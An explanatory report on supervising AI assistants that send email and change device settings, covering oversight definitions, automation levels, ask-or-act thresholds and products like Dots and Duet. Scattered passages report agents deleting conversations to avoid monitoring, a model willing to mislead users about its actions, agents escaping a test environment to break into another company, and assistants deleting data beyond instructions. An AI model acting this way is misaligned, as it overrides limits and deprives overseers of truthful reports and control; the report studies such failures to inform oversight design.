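# Human-on-the-loop oversight of AI assistants that manage communications and equipment

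## What on-the-loop supervision is

In human-on-the-loop oversight, an automated system acts without waiting for permission while a person watches it and can step in. The phrase has a long history in military writing about robotic weapons. It now also applies to AI systems that send email, answer messages, arrange meetings and change the settings of networks and devices for someone who is busy with other things.

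For example, the office manager of a small firm might spend a Tuesday in meetings while an AI assistant has access to the manager's mailbox and the office router's control panel. An AI assistant is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts, which many sources call an agent. Between nine and five, it answers forty emails, mostly to confirm appointments or send documents clients asked for. At eleven, it also moves the office Wi-Fi to a different radio channel because a neighbour's network has been interfering with video calls. The manager is the assistant's supervisor, the person who answers for its actions and can intervene in them.

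Nobody approved the forty replies individually because the manager had given the assistant a standing permission in the spring to answer routine client mail and keep the Wi-Fi working. A standing permission is authority given once for a whole class of actions. For anything outside that class, the assistant sends an approval prompt, which is a request to accept or refuse one proposed action before it happens. The firm could also use an automated check, which is software, often a second AI model, that allows or blocks actions in the manager's place. Or it could set a veto window, in which the assistant announces that a reply will go out in ten minutes and the manager can cancel it until then.

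Router mistakes and email mistakes need different repairs. If the new channel turns out to be worse, the manager can order a rollback, which returns the router to its earlier state. If the change has knocked out the Wi-Fi, the manager needs out-of-band access, a way in that depends on neither the system being changed nor the assistant, such as a cable from a laptop to the router. A delivered email cannot be rolled back, so if reply 23 quoted last year's price, the only remedy is compensation, a new action that repairs the effects, in this case a correction and probably an apology. To find reply 23, the manager needs an audit log, a lasting record of what the assistant did, on whose authority and with what result. An override is any human act that stops, replaces or reverses what the assistant is doing.

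### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result. A person is in the loop when the cycle cannot finish without them. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, applied the idea to military robots and distinguished three cases:

- A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command.
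- A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires by itself, under an operator who can override it.
- A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

An in-the-loop assistant would have sent the office manager forty-one approval prompts that Tuesday, and every client would have waited until the manager was between meetings. An out-of-the-loop assistant would have done the same things as the on-the-loop one, but nobody could have stopped it. When nothing goes wrong, an outsider could not tell the on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop arrangements apart.

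Human Rights Watch counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop. It classed existing defences against rockets and shells as automatic instead, because they run through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, but it reported doubts about how well people can supervise them. US forces use one such system, C-RAM, to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The military analyst Peter W. Singer put the time for overriding it at half a second, and thought few operators would challenge the system's decision in that time. Germany's Mantis system could open fire 4.5 seconds after detecting a target, and Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator who "monitored" it could also override it. Israel's Iron Dome needed an operator's command to fire, so it was in the loop by definition, but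 the operator had to give the command almost at once for the interception to work.

The US military's first directive on autonomous weapons, in 2012, used the term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for the on-the-loop kind. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the directive confined such weapons to local defence against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, and barred them from selecting people as targets. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), uses the term "operator-supervised" instead. Its definition requires a design that lets operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon has failed. This is more demanding than a bare power to override. An office assistant with a stop command that only the assistant itself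 can carry out would not meet the requirement, because the command might not work when the assistant has failed.

Whether a human is in or on the loop can depend on policy as much as on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drones, which the defence company Anduril has marketed as having an "operator on the loop". The drones can fly a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, so in practice the human is in the loop. An office manager can switch an AI assistant between the two arrangements in a few seconds by turning approval prompts on or off.

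The terms remain unsettled even in the military, where they are oldest. Just Security reports that people routinely confuse them, and that the White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. US commanders also revised their doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026. Bloomberg reported in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* that the new text foresees a move from "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. This distinction depends on who starts an action, whereas Human Rights Watch's depends on who has to authorise it. An assistant that drafts a reply unasked and then waits for approval has initiated the action, but the manager is still in the loop by Human Rights Watch's older definition.

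European policy uses the phrase more broadly. The European Union's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI define human-on-the-loop as the capability for human intervention during a system's design cycle, together with monitoring of its operation. By that definition, an engineer who rewrote the assistant's instructions in March and reads a monthly report is on the loop. The broader definition has some merit, because many of the most important choices, such as which accounts the assistant can reach, are made before it sends any email. But it would also let an organisation claim on-the-loop oversight on a day when nobody could stop the assistant from sending a reply. The rest of this report uses the narrower sense from the weapons debate, in which the assistant acts without waiting for approval while a person monitors it in operation and can intervene.

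### Ten levels of automation

Engineers had a finer scale than these three categories long before AI assistants existed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The version most people cite comes from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000). The right-hand column below applies it to one email, a client's question about a price.

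| Level | What the computer does | The client's email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | The manager writes the reply |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The assistant lists every sensible answer |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It offers three drafts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It offers one draft, which the manager can send |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It sends the draft after the manager accepts |
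| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the draft in ten minutes unless the manager cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the reply and notifies the manager |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It sends the reply; the manager can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | It sends the reply and reports only what it classes as important |
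| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | It sends the reply; the manager has no say |

The person is in the loop up to level 5, where the assistant asks for approval before it acts. On-the-loop supervision covers levels 6 and 7. At level 6, the assistant acts unless the supervisor objects, so the supervisor can still prevent the action. At level 7, the assistant acts first, and the supervisor can only undo or repair the result. That difference matters a good deal when the assistant sends a price quotation but hardly at all when it changes a Wi-Fi channel. Level 8 is a borderline case because whether the manager is supervising depends on how often they open the log.

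Level 6 has strong critics in the weapons debate. In *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018) condensed the research on supervisory control into five levels for weapons. At the fourth, a program selects a target and gives a human a restricted time to veto. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, calls that level unacceptable. It argues that a short window leaves no room for deliberation and strengthens automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. How far this argument applies to office work depends mostly on the length of the window. Ten minutes is 1,200 times as long as C-RAM's half second, and most emails can wait ten minutes. But more time would solve at most part of the problem, because ICRAC also finds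 automation bias at the level where a human must approve each target, and rejects that level too.

An assistant's level of automation usually depends on the task and the stage of that task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. The office assistant has a high level of automation for the first two stages, because it reads all incoming mail and sorts the urgent from the trivial without asking anyone. When a client disputes a contract, the last two stages have a low level, because the assistant might propose one reply but sends nothing until the manager approves. When the same assistant manages the router, it measures the interference, picks a channel and makes the change before reporting it.

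For a related reason, Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, object to a single scale of autonomy. They distinguish the authority that people delegate to a system, how long its goals and credentials persist, and how directly its actions affect the world. A single scale does not show that a weak model with broad credentials can do more damage than a strong one with none.

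### Whether the supervisor may, can and would intervene

The word "oversight" covers three separate questions: whether the person is allowed to intervene, whether they can do so in time, and whether they would notice that they need to.

Permission is the easiest of these to check, because it depends on account settings and job descriptions. The office manager can cancel a reply, withdraw the assistant's standing permission or disconnect it. An employee whose IT department connected the assistant may not have those rights, even though clients see that employee's name on every message. Having the rights is weak evidence that someone uses them, though. Zhu and Cai call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

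Whether a supervisor can intervene in time depends on how fast the action takes effect and where the supervisor's attention is. Suppose each reply is held for ten minutes before it is sent, and the manager glances at the phone once an hour, between meetings. If the replies are spread evenly over the day, the manager has a one in six chance of seeing any given reply before it leaves. The manager therefore sees about seven of the forty replies while they can still be cancelled. The other thirty-three leave unseen, although the manager had the right to stop every one of them. For the router, the time to intervene runs from the change until the harm becomes serious. If the new channel cuts everyone off at eleven and the manager comes out of a meeting at half past twelve, the change is easy to roll back, but the office has lost ninety minutes.

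Noticing is harder to design for. Reply 23, with last year's price in it, looks like the replies around it, and a notification that forty messages went out doesn't show the error. To catch it, the manager needs situation awareness, which means knowing what the assistant is doing, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Over-reliance, which is accepting the assistant's work or leaving it unchecked when checking would have been right, makes noticing less likely. If the manager spots half of the wrong replies that come up in time, the chance of stopping any one wrong reply is half of one sixth, or one in twelve. These figures are invented, but real ones would combine in the same way, and a low value for either timing or noticing is enough to make the permission nearly worthless.

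The US definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that the operator be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, but not that the operator would recognise when to intervene. An assistant can also make this harder to recognise. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* quotes an Axios reporter on security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating, some of which involve agents deleting conversations so that people could not monitor them.

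### Assistants in use in late 2026

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that run continuously. According to The Indian Express, each Dot works in its own cloud computer with its own browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. It signs in to websites with saved passwords that are hidden from the underlying model. Companies can give a Dot its own identity and credentials, which should make it easier to tell the assistant's actions from those of the person it works for. Without an assigned task, a Dot still does research in the user's connected apps, but with read-only access, so its level of automation is high for gathering information and low for acting. OpenAI also emphasises that users can step in at any time, but this does not mean they will be watching when they need to.

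Meta had released its own agent, Muse, less than a month earlier. It books travel and manages email, according to CBS News, and is aimed more at consumers, while Dots is designed more for professional work. The market researcher Sensor Tower estimated that Muse was downloaded about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. The Indian Express lists Instinct, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and Microsoft's Autopilot among the competitors.

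All of these products depend on the assistant staying within its permissions, and developers do not assume that it will. The day before the Dots launch, an OpenAI safety executive said the company would hold back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen just short of its standard for keeping to assigned tasks and permissions, CBS News reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played down the delay, saying the model was a little worse on a few evaluations. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

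Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has replaced approval prompts in its apps with automated checks. This moves the manager from in the loop to on the loop. Actions now wait for approval from software instead of the manager, who watches for any that the software wrongly allows.

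## When the assistant acts alone and when it asks

An assistant that normally works without waiting still needs a rule for when to stop and ask. Pattie Maes's *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994) describes an early one, used by an email assistant her group built at MIT. The assistant watched how its user filed, forwarded and deleted mail. When a new message came in, it looked for similar messages in its memory, predicted what the user would do and gave the prediction a confidence score. The user set two thresholds. If the score passed only the lower "tell-me" threshold, the assistant suggested the action and waited for approval. If it also passed the higher "do-it" threshold, the assistant acted alone. If it passed neither, the assistant left the message where it was.

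Mail programs of the time could already follow rules that users wrote, but users had to notice when a rule would help, state it formally and revise it whenever their habits changed. The learning assistant removed most of that work. However, its confidence score did not account for how serious a mistake would be. A score of 95% is high enough for filing a newsletter but much too low for quoting a price to a client.

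### Weighing the cost of a mistake

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program Eric Horvitz worked on at Microsoft Research that added automatic scheduling to the Outlook mail program. LookOut read the message the user had open and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something because of it. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save.

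Horvitz started with the choice between acting and doing nothing. The user either wants the service or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, then:

- Expected utility of acting = p × U(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(act, unwanted)
- Expected utility of doing nothing = p × U(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(nothing, unwanted)

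On a graph against p, these are two straight lines. Doing nothing is better at low p and acting is better at high p, and the lines cross at a threshold that Horvitz called p*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives:

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Here harm is how much worse acting is than doing nothing when the user doesn't want the service, and benefit is how much better acting is when the user does. If the two are equal, the program should act whenever p, the probability that the user wants the service, is above one half. If the harm is thirty times the benefit, p has to exceed 30/31, or about 0.968.

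Asking adds another line to the graph. A needless question usually bothers the user less than a needless action, but asking also delays an action the user wanted. Asking is therefore often the best choice for middling values of p, which lie between a lower threshold for asking and a higher one for acting. These thresholds serve the same purpose as Maes's two, but they depend on how good or bad each outcome is for the user, so they change with the situation. For example, an unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on other work, so the threshold for acting rises. LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

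Horvitz also looked for ways to make wrong guesses less harmful. If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a while and did nothing. Even when LookOut acted alone, the user still had to save the appointment, a check that is missing when an assistant sends email on its own.

### A worked example

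Suppose a client asks the office manager for a price. A right reply from the assistant saves the manager 2 minutes, a wrong one costs 60 minutes of correcting and apologising, and an approval prompt takes half a minute to deal with. Let p now be the chance that the assistant's reply is right. Doing nothing, which leaves the manager to write the reply as usual, counts as zero. In minutes:

- Acting yields 2p − 60(1 − p).
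- Asking yields 2p − 0.5, if the manager catches every wrong draft.

The assistant should ask when p, the probability that its reply is right, is between 0.25 and about 0.992. Below 0.25, doing nothing is better than asking. Above about 0.992, acting is better than asking because the expected loss from a wrong reply, 60(1 − p) minutes, is less than the half minute a prompt takes.

The choice between asking and acting depends only on how much time a mistake would waste and how much time a prompt takes. The 2 minutes saved don't affect it, because the client gets the right reply either way. If a badly chosen Wi-Fi channel takes up 3 minutes of the manager's time instead of 60, the assistant can act alone from a p of about 0.833, by the same calculation. This is a good reason to give one assistant different rules for the router and the mailbox.

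The result changes a lot if the manager catches only a share c of the wrong drafts. Asking then yields 2p − 0.5 − 60(1 − p)(1 − c), because every wrong draft that gets through loses the full hour. The table shows the best choice for four values of c.

| Wrong drafts caught | Do nothing when p is | Ask when p is | Act when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.992 | above 0.992 |
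| 90% | below 0.813 | 0.813 to 0.991 | above 0.991 |
| 50% | below 0.953 | 0.953 to 0.983 | above 0.983 |
| 13.6% | below 0.968 | never | above 0.968 |

The last row uses a measured rate, whose source is given under "Why people approve actions they should stop". At that rate, asking is never the best choice. It beats doing nothing only when p is above about 0.972, and at those values acting is better still. With these costs, asking is worthwhile only if the manager catches more than about 26% of the wrong drafts.

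When an assistant is right 98% of the time, asking a perfect checker gains 1.46 minutes per email and acting alone gains 0.76. If the checker catches only 13.6% of mistakes, asking gains 0.42, so the manager would be better off without the prompts. But a weak checker doesn't justify more autonomy in general. When the assistant is right 90% of the time, doing nothing is the best option in the bottom row, so the manager should go back to writing the replies. It is better to raise the catch rate c or make mistakes less harmful.

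The example depends on several assumptions:

- The assistant knows p. If it reports 0.995 and is right nine times in ten, it will act when it should have asked or done nothing.
- Every wrong reply costs the same hour. In practice most mistakes cost a minute or two and a few cost a client.
- The manager never rejects a right draft, and a wrong draft that the manager catches costs nothing beyond the half minute.
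- The manager answers every prompt, and the client doesn't mind the wait.
- The cost of a prompt and the share of errors caught stay the same however many prompts arrive.

The last assumption is probably the furthest from the truth. In describing its always-on agent Claude Duet, Anthropic called approval fatigue "a serious issue" because people who get too many requests learn to tap through them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reported. If so, a designer can't choose the rule for each action separately. A prompt about a trivial email makes the manager less likely to read the next one, which may be about a contract, and the designer should count that risk along with the half minute the prompt takes.

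### When nobody answers

LookOut could treat silence as a no because doing nothing caused no harm. But when a meeting is scheduled, the other people turn up whether or not the user has answered the assistant's question. Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe encountered this problem in Electric Elves, a trial that began in 2000 at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, and analysed it in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). Each researcher in the trial had a software assistant called Friday, which tracked its user's location and rescheduled meetings that the user seemed likely to miss.

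In the first version, Friday learned simple rules from its user's past decisions, including rules about when to ask. If it asked and got no answer within a time limit, it acted alone. This went wrong in several ways. One user's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division's director because it had drawn too broad a rule from its examples. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out. Another postponed a single meeting almost fifty times, five minutes at a time. Its rule reflected the user's wishes fairly well but didn't account for the people waiting in the room. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

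The designers concluded that handing over a decision once, to either the person or the assistant, was too rigid. They replaced it with what they called a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of who holds the decision and for how long. For example, Friday might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again, and decide alone only if there was still no answer. The delay causes some disruption, but much less than a wrong cancellation, and it gives the person another chance to reply.

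To choose among such sequences, Friday used a Markov decision process, a method for planning actions whose results are uncertain. It accounted for how good each party's decision was likely to be, how likely the user was to answer by a given time, and how much the delay would harm everyone else. Each repeated postponement carried a larger penalty, which addressed the problem of the fifty delays. The researchers reported that the serious mistakes did not recur and that most of the remaining ones were small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. They tested their own system on their own group, so the trial is better evidence of how simple rules fail than of how often the planned sequences would work elsewhere.

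The same idea applies in the office. Suppose the client needs the price by three o'clock and the manager is in a meeting until four. An assistant that can only ask or act must either miss the deadline or guess the price. One that can plan a sequence could ask the manager at two, send the client a short email at a quarter to three saying the price will follow later in the afternoon, and ask the manager again at four. The email would still go out in the manager's name, but a mistake in it would do far less harm than a wrong price.

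### How Dots and Duet divide actions

Current products mostly use the kind of action to decide whether an assistant can act alone. OpenAI's Dots, for example, have the most freedom in the read-only research they do without an assigned task. They can save private notes on what they find, but their research tools cannot send messages, change content in apps or control a browser or computer, according to an OpenAI help page quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. To act on a finding, a Dot has to follow the ordinary rules.

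Engadget reports in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that Dots come with built-in rules for when to act alone and when to ask, and that users can add their own. A custom rule can allow a kind of action, require approval for it or block it, according to *OpenAI, yapay zeka ajanı Dot’u tanıttı* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Users can therefore choose a level of automation for each kind of action, within limits that OpenAI sets. Custom rules cannot let the background research tools send or change anything.

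In one of OpenAI's launch examples, a tester's Dot noticed, without being asked to look, that the tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. It prepared the invoice and asked for the tester's approval before sending it, the only step that reached another person.

A Dot needs the user's explicit consent for the most serious actions. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* gives changing passwords and permanently deleting data as examples. DonanımHaber describes a stricter arrangement for passwords, in which users make the change themselves. Either way, the Dot can't act alone, however high p is. In Horvitz's terms, OpenAI has judged the harm from a mistake to be so large that no realistic level of confidence would justify acting without asking.

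OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "a separate check before dots act". DonanımHaber reports that this automated check compares a proposed action with the user's instructions, the custom rules and OpenAI's security requirements. It also covers actions that need no approval, so it matters most when the supervisor isn't watching.

Claude Duet, which Anthropic was offering as a research preview in October 2026, sets some of these limits differently. Help Net Security reports that Duet asks before it sends potentially sensitive messages, makes payments or deletes information. A user cannot give standing permission for payments or new accounts and must approve each one. Duet may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter someone else's account, even if the user approves. Its background routines follow the same rules as its other work,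 whereas a Dot's background research can only read.

### Limits in software and limits in instructions

A rule can be built into the software around the model, making an action impossible without approval, or given to the model as an instruction not to take the action. The read-only research tools use the software approach. A Dot in that mode has no tool for sending email, so the restriction doesn't depend on it following an instruction.

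Many of the rules users write are instructions. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends several, including never to send a message until the user has approved its exact wording and recipients, and to treat a budget as a spending limit, not permission to buy. These rules are sensible and express distinctions that a settings menu rarely offers, but the model has to retain each instruction, recognise when it applies and follow it. One assistant deleted much of its user's inbox after losing track of an instruction to ask first. Tom's Guide also warns that telling a Dot to keep something private does not restrict its access, and advises readers to disconnect any app they don't want it to use.

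Payments involve both kinds of rule. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, and that every purchase through it needs a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. A web page that persuades the assistant to buy something can't pass that check. But Dots can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' websites, so Tom's Guide suggests giving the Dot a single spending rule that covers every payment method.

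Anthropic makes a similar argument for Duet's approval prompts. The prompt appears outside the model, so nothing the assistant reads on a web page can answer it. It also shows the proposed action, its content and its destination, including the recipients of a message. These details help the supervisor much more than the assistant's own summary would, because a confused or manipulated assistant could describe a bad action as harmless.

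Software enforces the permission a person gave, even if it is broader than they intended. The YouTuber Matt Robb asked Meta's agent Muse to help sell some items online, and it sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. Robb at first thought the agent had acted without permission, but he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time" for a message template that included the pickup address, as Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* recounts. A standing permission covers every later case of the same kind, but Robb had only the first in mind. A label such as "send this address to every buyer who makes an offer" might have stopped him.

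An automated check can sometimes catch an action that the assistant is allowed to take but the user didn't intend. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an assistant to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a software project. The assistant listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic designed its check to block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The assistant can't skip such a check, but the check relies on another model's judgement, which can also be wrong.

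Automated checks can also run at a scale that approval prompts can't. In August 2026, Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions, and a monitor that examines actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The monitor therefore rarely interrupts the agents, but the block rate doesn't show how many harmful decisions it missed or how many of the blocked ones were harmless.

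### Whether the model keeps to its permissions

Instructions work only if the model follows them, so its tendency to stay within them is itself a safety property. CBS News reported that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on this property in September 2026. Business Standard gave a more worrying reason for the model's delay, a high willingness to mislead users about its actions. A supervisor may be able to repair the damage when an assistant exceeds its permissions and reports it truthfully, but if the assistant also misreports what it did, the notifications that on-the-loop supervision relies on become worthless.

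By November, OpenAI was presenting the delay as an example of its policy. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. For later models, OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company has introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

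The same document warns against relying on software barriers alone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that isolation is not enough to contain highly capable models. It now combines isolation, monitoring and training so that if one fails, another may still prevent the harm. This supports giving an office assistant both kinds of rule: software limits on actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, and instructions for finer distinctions that software limits can't make.

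OpenAI also tries to train models to judge for themselves when to ask. Its Model Spec is the public description of how its models should behave. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the document instructs models to check with the user when they expect that the user might not endorse the request on reflection. The autumn 2026 revision also let users explicitly override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but reported a Claude model's opinion that it made no practical difference. When a user overrides the principle, the supervisor gets less warning.

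### How people set the rules in practice

People let an assistant act without asking more often as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. By default, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned it on in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%.

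Experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the assistant), and the most experienced users interrupted about 9%. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt because they can refuse the next one, whereas those who have turned the prompts off can only step in while the assistant is working. The two trends suggest a move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop supervision.

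The study doesn't show whether the move was wise. Part of it may be people adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves, as Anthropic acknowledges. The people who reached 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start. In the terms of the worked example, a user could reasonably drop the prompts because the assistant's p had gone up or because they had noticed that they weren't reading the prompts anyway, and the usage figures would look the same in both cases.

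On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These pauses can catch misunderstandings that a distracted supervisor would miss, but the assistant asks only when it recognises its own uncertainty, so they don't catch mistakes it is confident about.

Most of this work either left plenty of time to correct mistakes or needed none. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, though the longest ones grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In a separate sample of tool calls, the individual operations that assistants carry out through software, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software development made up a large part of that sample, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their files. On the office assistant's Tuesday,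 by contrast, forty of its forty-one actions were emails, so about 98% of what it did was irreversible.

A higher interruption rate does not mean that people stopped the right actions. If an assistant makes a serious mistake in 20 of 1,000 turns and its user interrupts 90, those interruptions could catch all 20 mistakes or none. A user may interrupt because the assistant is slow, or because they have changed their mind about what they want. Measuring how well the user supervises requires knowing which turns contained the mistakes and counting how many of those the user stopped.

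## Supervising messages sent in a person's name

Nearly all of the office assistant's irreversible actions are emails. Before a reply reaches a client, the assistant has read the thread, guessed what the client wants, written the text and picked the recipients. A supervisor who looks only at the finished text misses much of this.

### One message, stage by stage

Suppose a client replies to an old thread on Tuesday morning: "Can you do the same for us this year? Please copy in Dana. We need it by Friday."

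The assistant first reads the thread and searches the mailbox for related material. It may miss the February email that announced new prices, or pick up an internal note about the lowest price the firm would accept. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) warns that an email assistant can draw on any document in a mailbox unless designers restrict the search. The manager normally sees none of this. Listing the documents used beside the draft would show that the price came from last year's quotation.

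Next, the assistant has to infer what the client wants. "The same" could mean the same products, or the same products at the same price. If the assistant guesses wrong, it will write a fluent, polite reply to a question the client didn't ask, and the manager is unlikely to notice the mistake from the reply alone. If the assistant states its guess in one line above the draft, the manager can check it in seconds.

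The draft can disclose too much as well as contain wrong facts. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (2026) examines requests that look like ordinary business but press for private details, and points out that an assistant's access to information doesn't entitle the recipient to it. A supervisor who reads the draft can catch either problem if they know what the right answer is. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the activity record of a company's email assistant that wrote a message about an event and then waited for approval. The reviewer changed the event date to October 31, and the assistant rewrote the message. A manager who has forgotten the February price rise would not correct a draft that gets the price wrong.

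When a user asks the assistant to message Dana, it has to decide which Dana the user means. In an example from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), a user asks an assistant to tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday, and the assistant might pick them by how often they have recently met or emailed the user. A client in the middle of a dispute would also rank high on that measure. A supervisor can probably spot a wrong recipient more easily than any other mistake, provided the screen shows full addresses and not just first names.

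The assistant may send the message from the wrong account or send it twice. Unless the software delays the message, the manager first learns of it from a notification, when it is too late to cancel.

If an assistant emails a client the wrong price in a manager's name, the client may reply, "Great, please go ahead." The assistant may treat this as a routine confirmation and book the delivery. The reply would be the manager's clearest sign that someone has acted on the wrong price, but the manager may never see it, because the assistant handles that email too. Replies that accept something are worth showing to the supervisor even when the messages they answer were not shown.

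### Why a sent message is hard to take back

Once a client has read a mistaken quotation, deleting it from the firm's own mailbox changes nothing for them. The client may already have turned down another supplier because of it, or forwarded it to people the firm doesn't know. A correction sent to the client may not reach those people, and it quickly becomes less useful. If it is sent within a minute or two, it may arrive before anyone has acted on the mistake, but a week later it may start an argument about who pays.

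Messages that disclose private information are worse than those with correctable errors, because a correction can't make the recipient forget what they learned. Course slides from UT Austin on coding assistants note that recovery tools can restore files but not privacy, and recommend always requiring approval for outward, irreversible actions. In an office, following that advice would mean approving every email before the assistant sends it.

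### Drafts, delays, limits and corrections

The table compares less drastic ways to supervise outgoing mail with a drafts-only arrangement, in which the assistant writes replies but only the manager can send them. It uses the office's forty replies a day and the times from the earlier worked example (half a minute to check a draft and an hour to repair a wrong reply).

| Control | What it prevents | What still gets through | Cost |
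|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Errors the manager notices | Errors that look right | 20 minutes of checking a day; clients wait for the manager |
| Ten-minute delay | Errors the manager notices in the seven or so replies seen in time | Errors in the other thirty-three | Every reply leaves 10 minutes later |
| Replies only to people already in the thread | Mail to strangers | Wrong content sent to the right person | A prompt for each new recipient |
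| Approval for prices, dates and promises | Commitments that the software recognises and the manager rejects | Commitments in unusual wording | Half a minute for each one, plus the wait |
| Correction afterwards | Further harm, if it arrives in time | The original error | An hour for each wrong reply |

Twenty minutes of checking a day is a lot compared with what these tools save. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a six-month field experiment across 66 firms in which people with access to a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email, or about 24 minutes per working day. If that figure doesn't already allow for checking, the manager would save only about four minutes a day.

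Gmail's "undo send" button works by delaying a message for up to 30 seconds. This suits people because they tend to notice a mistake just after pressing send, while still looking at the screen, but nobody is looking when an assistant sends a message. If a message is held for d minutes and the supervisor checks every t minutes, the chance of seeing it in time is d/t, up to a maximum of 1. For a manager who checks hourly, a 30-second hold gives a chance of 1 in 120. An hour's hold lets the manager see every message before it goes out, but adds three hours to an exchange that needs three replies from the assistant.

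Reading everything during that hour takes the same 20 minutes a day as drafts-only mode. The main difference is that on a day when the manager doesn't look, delayed messages all go out, while drafts stay unsent. A delay therefore suits appointment confirmations, where silence is usually worse than a small error, and drafts-only mode suits price quotations.

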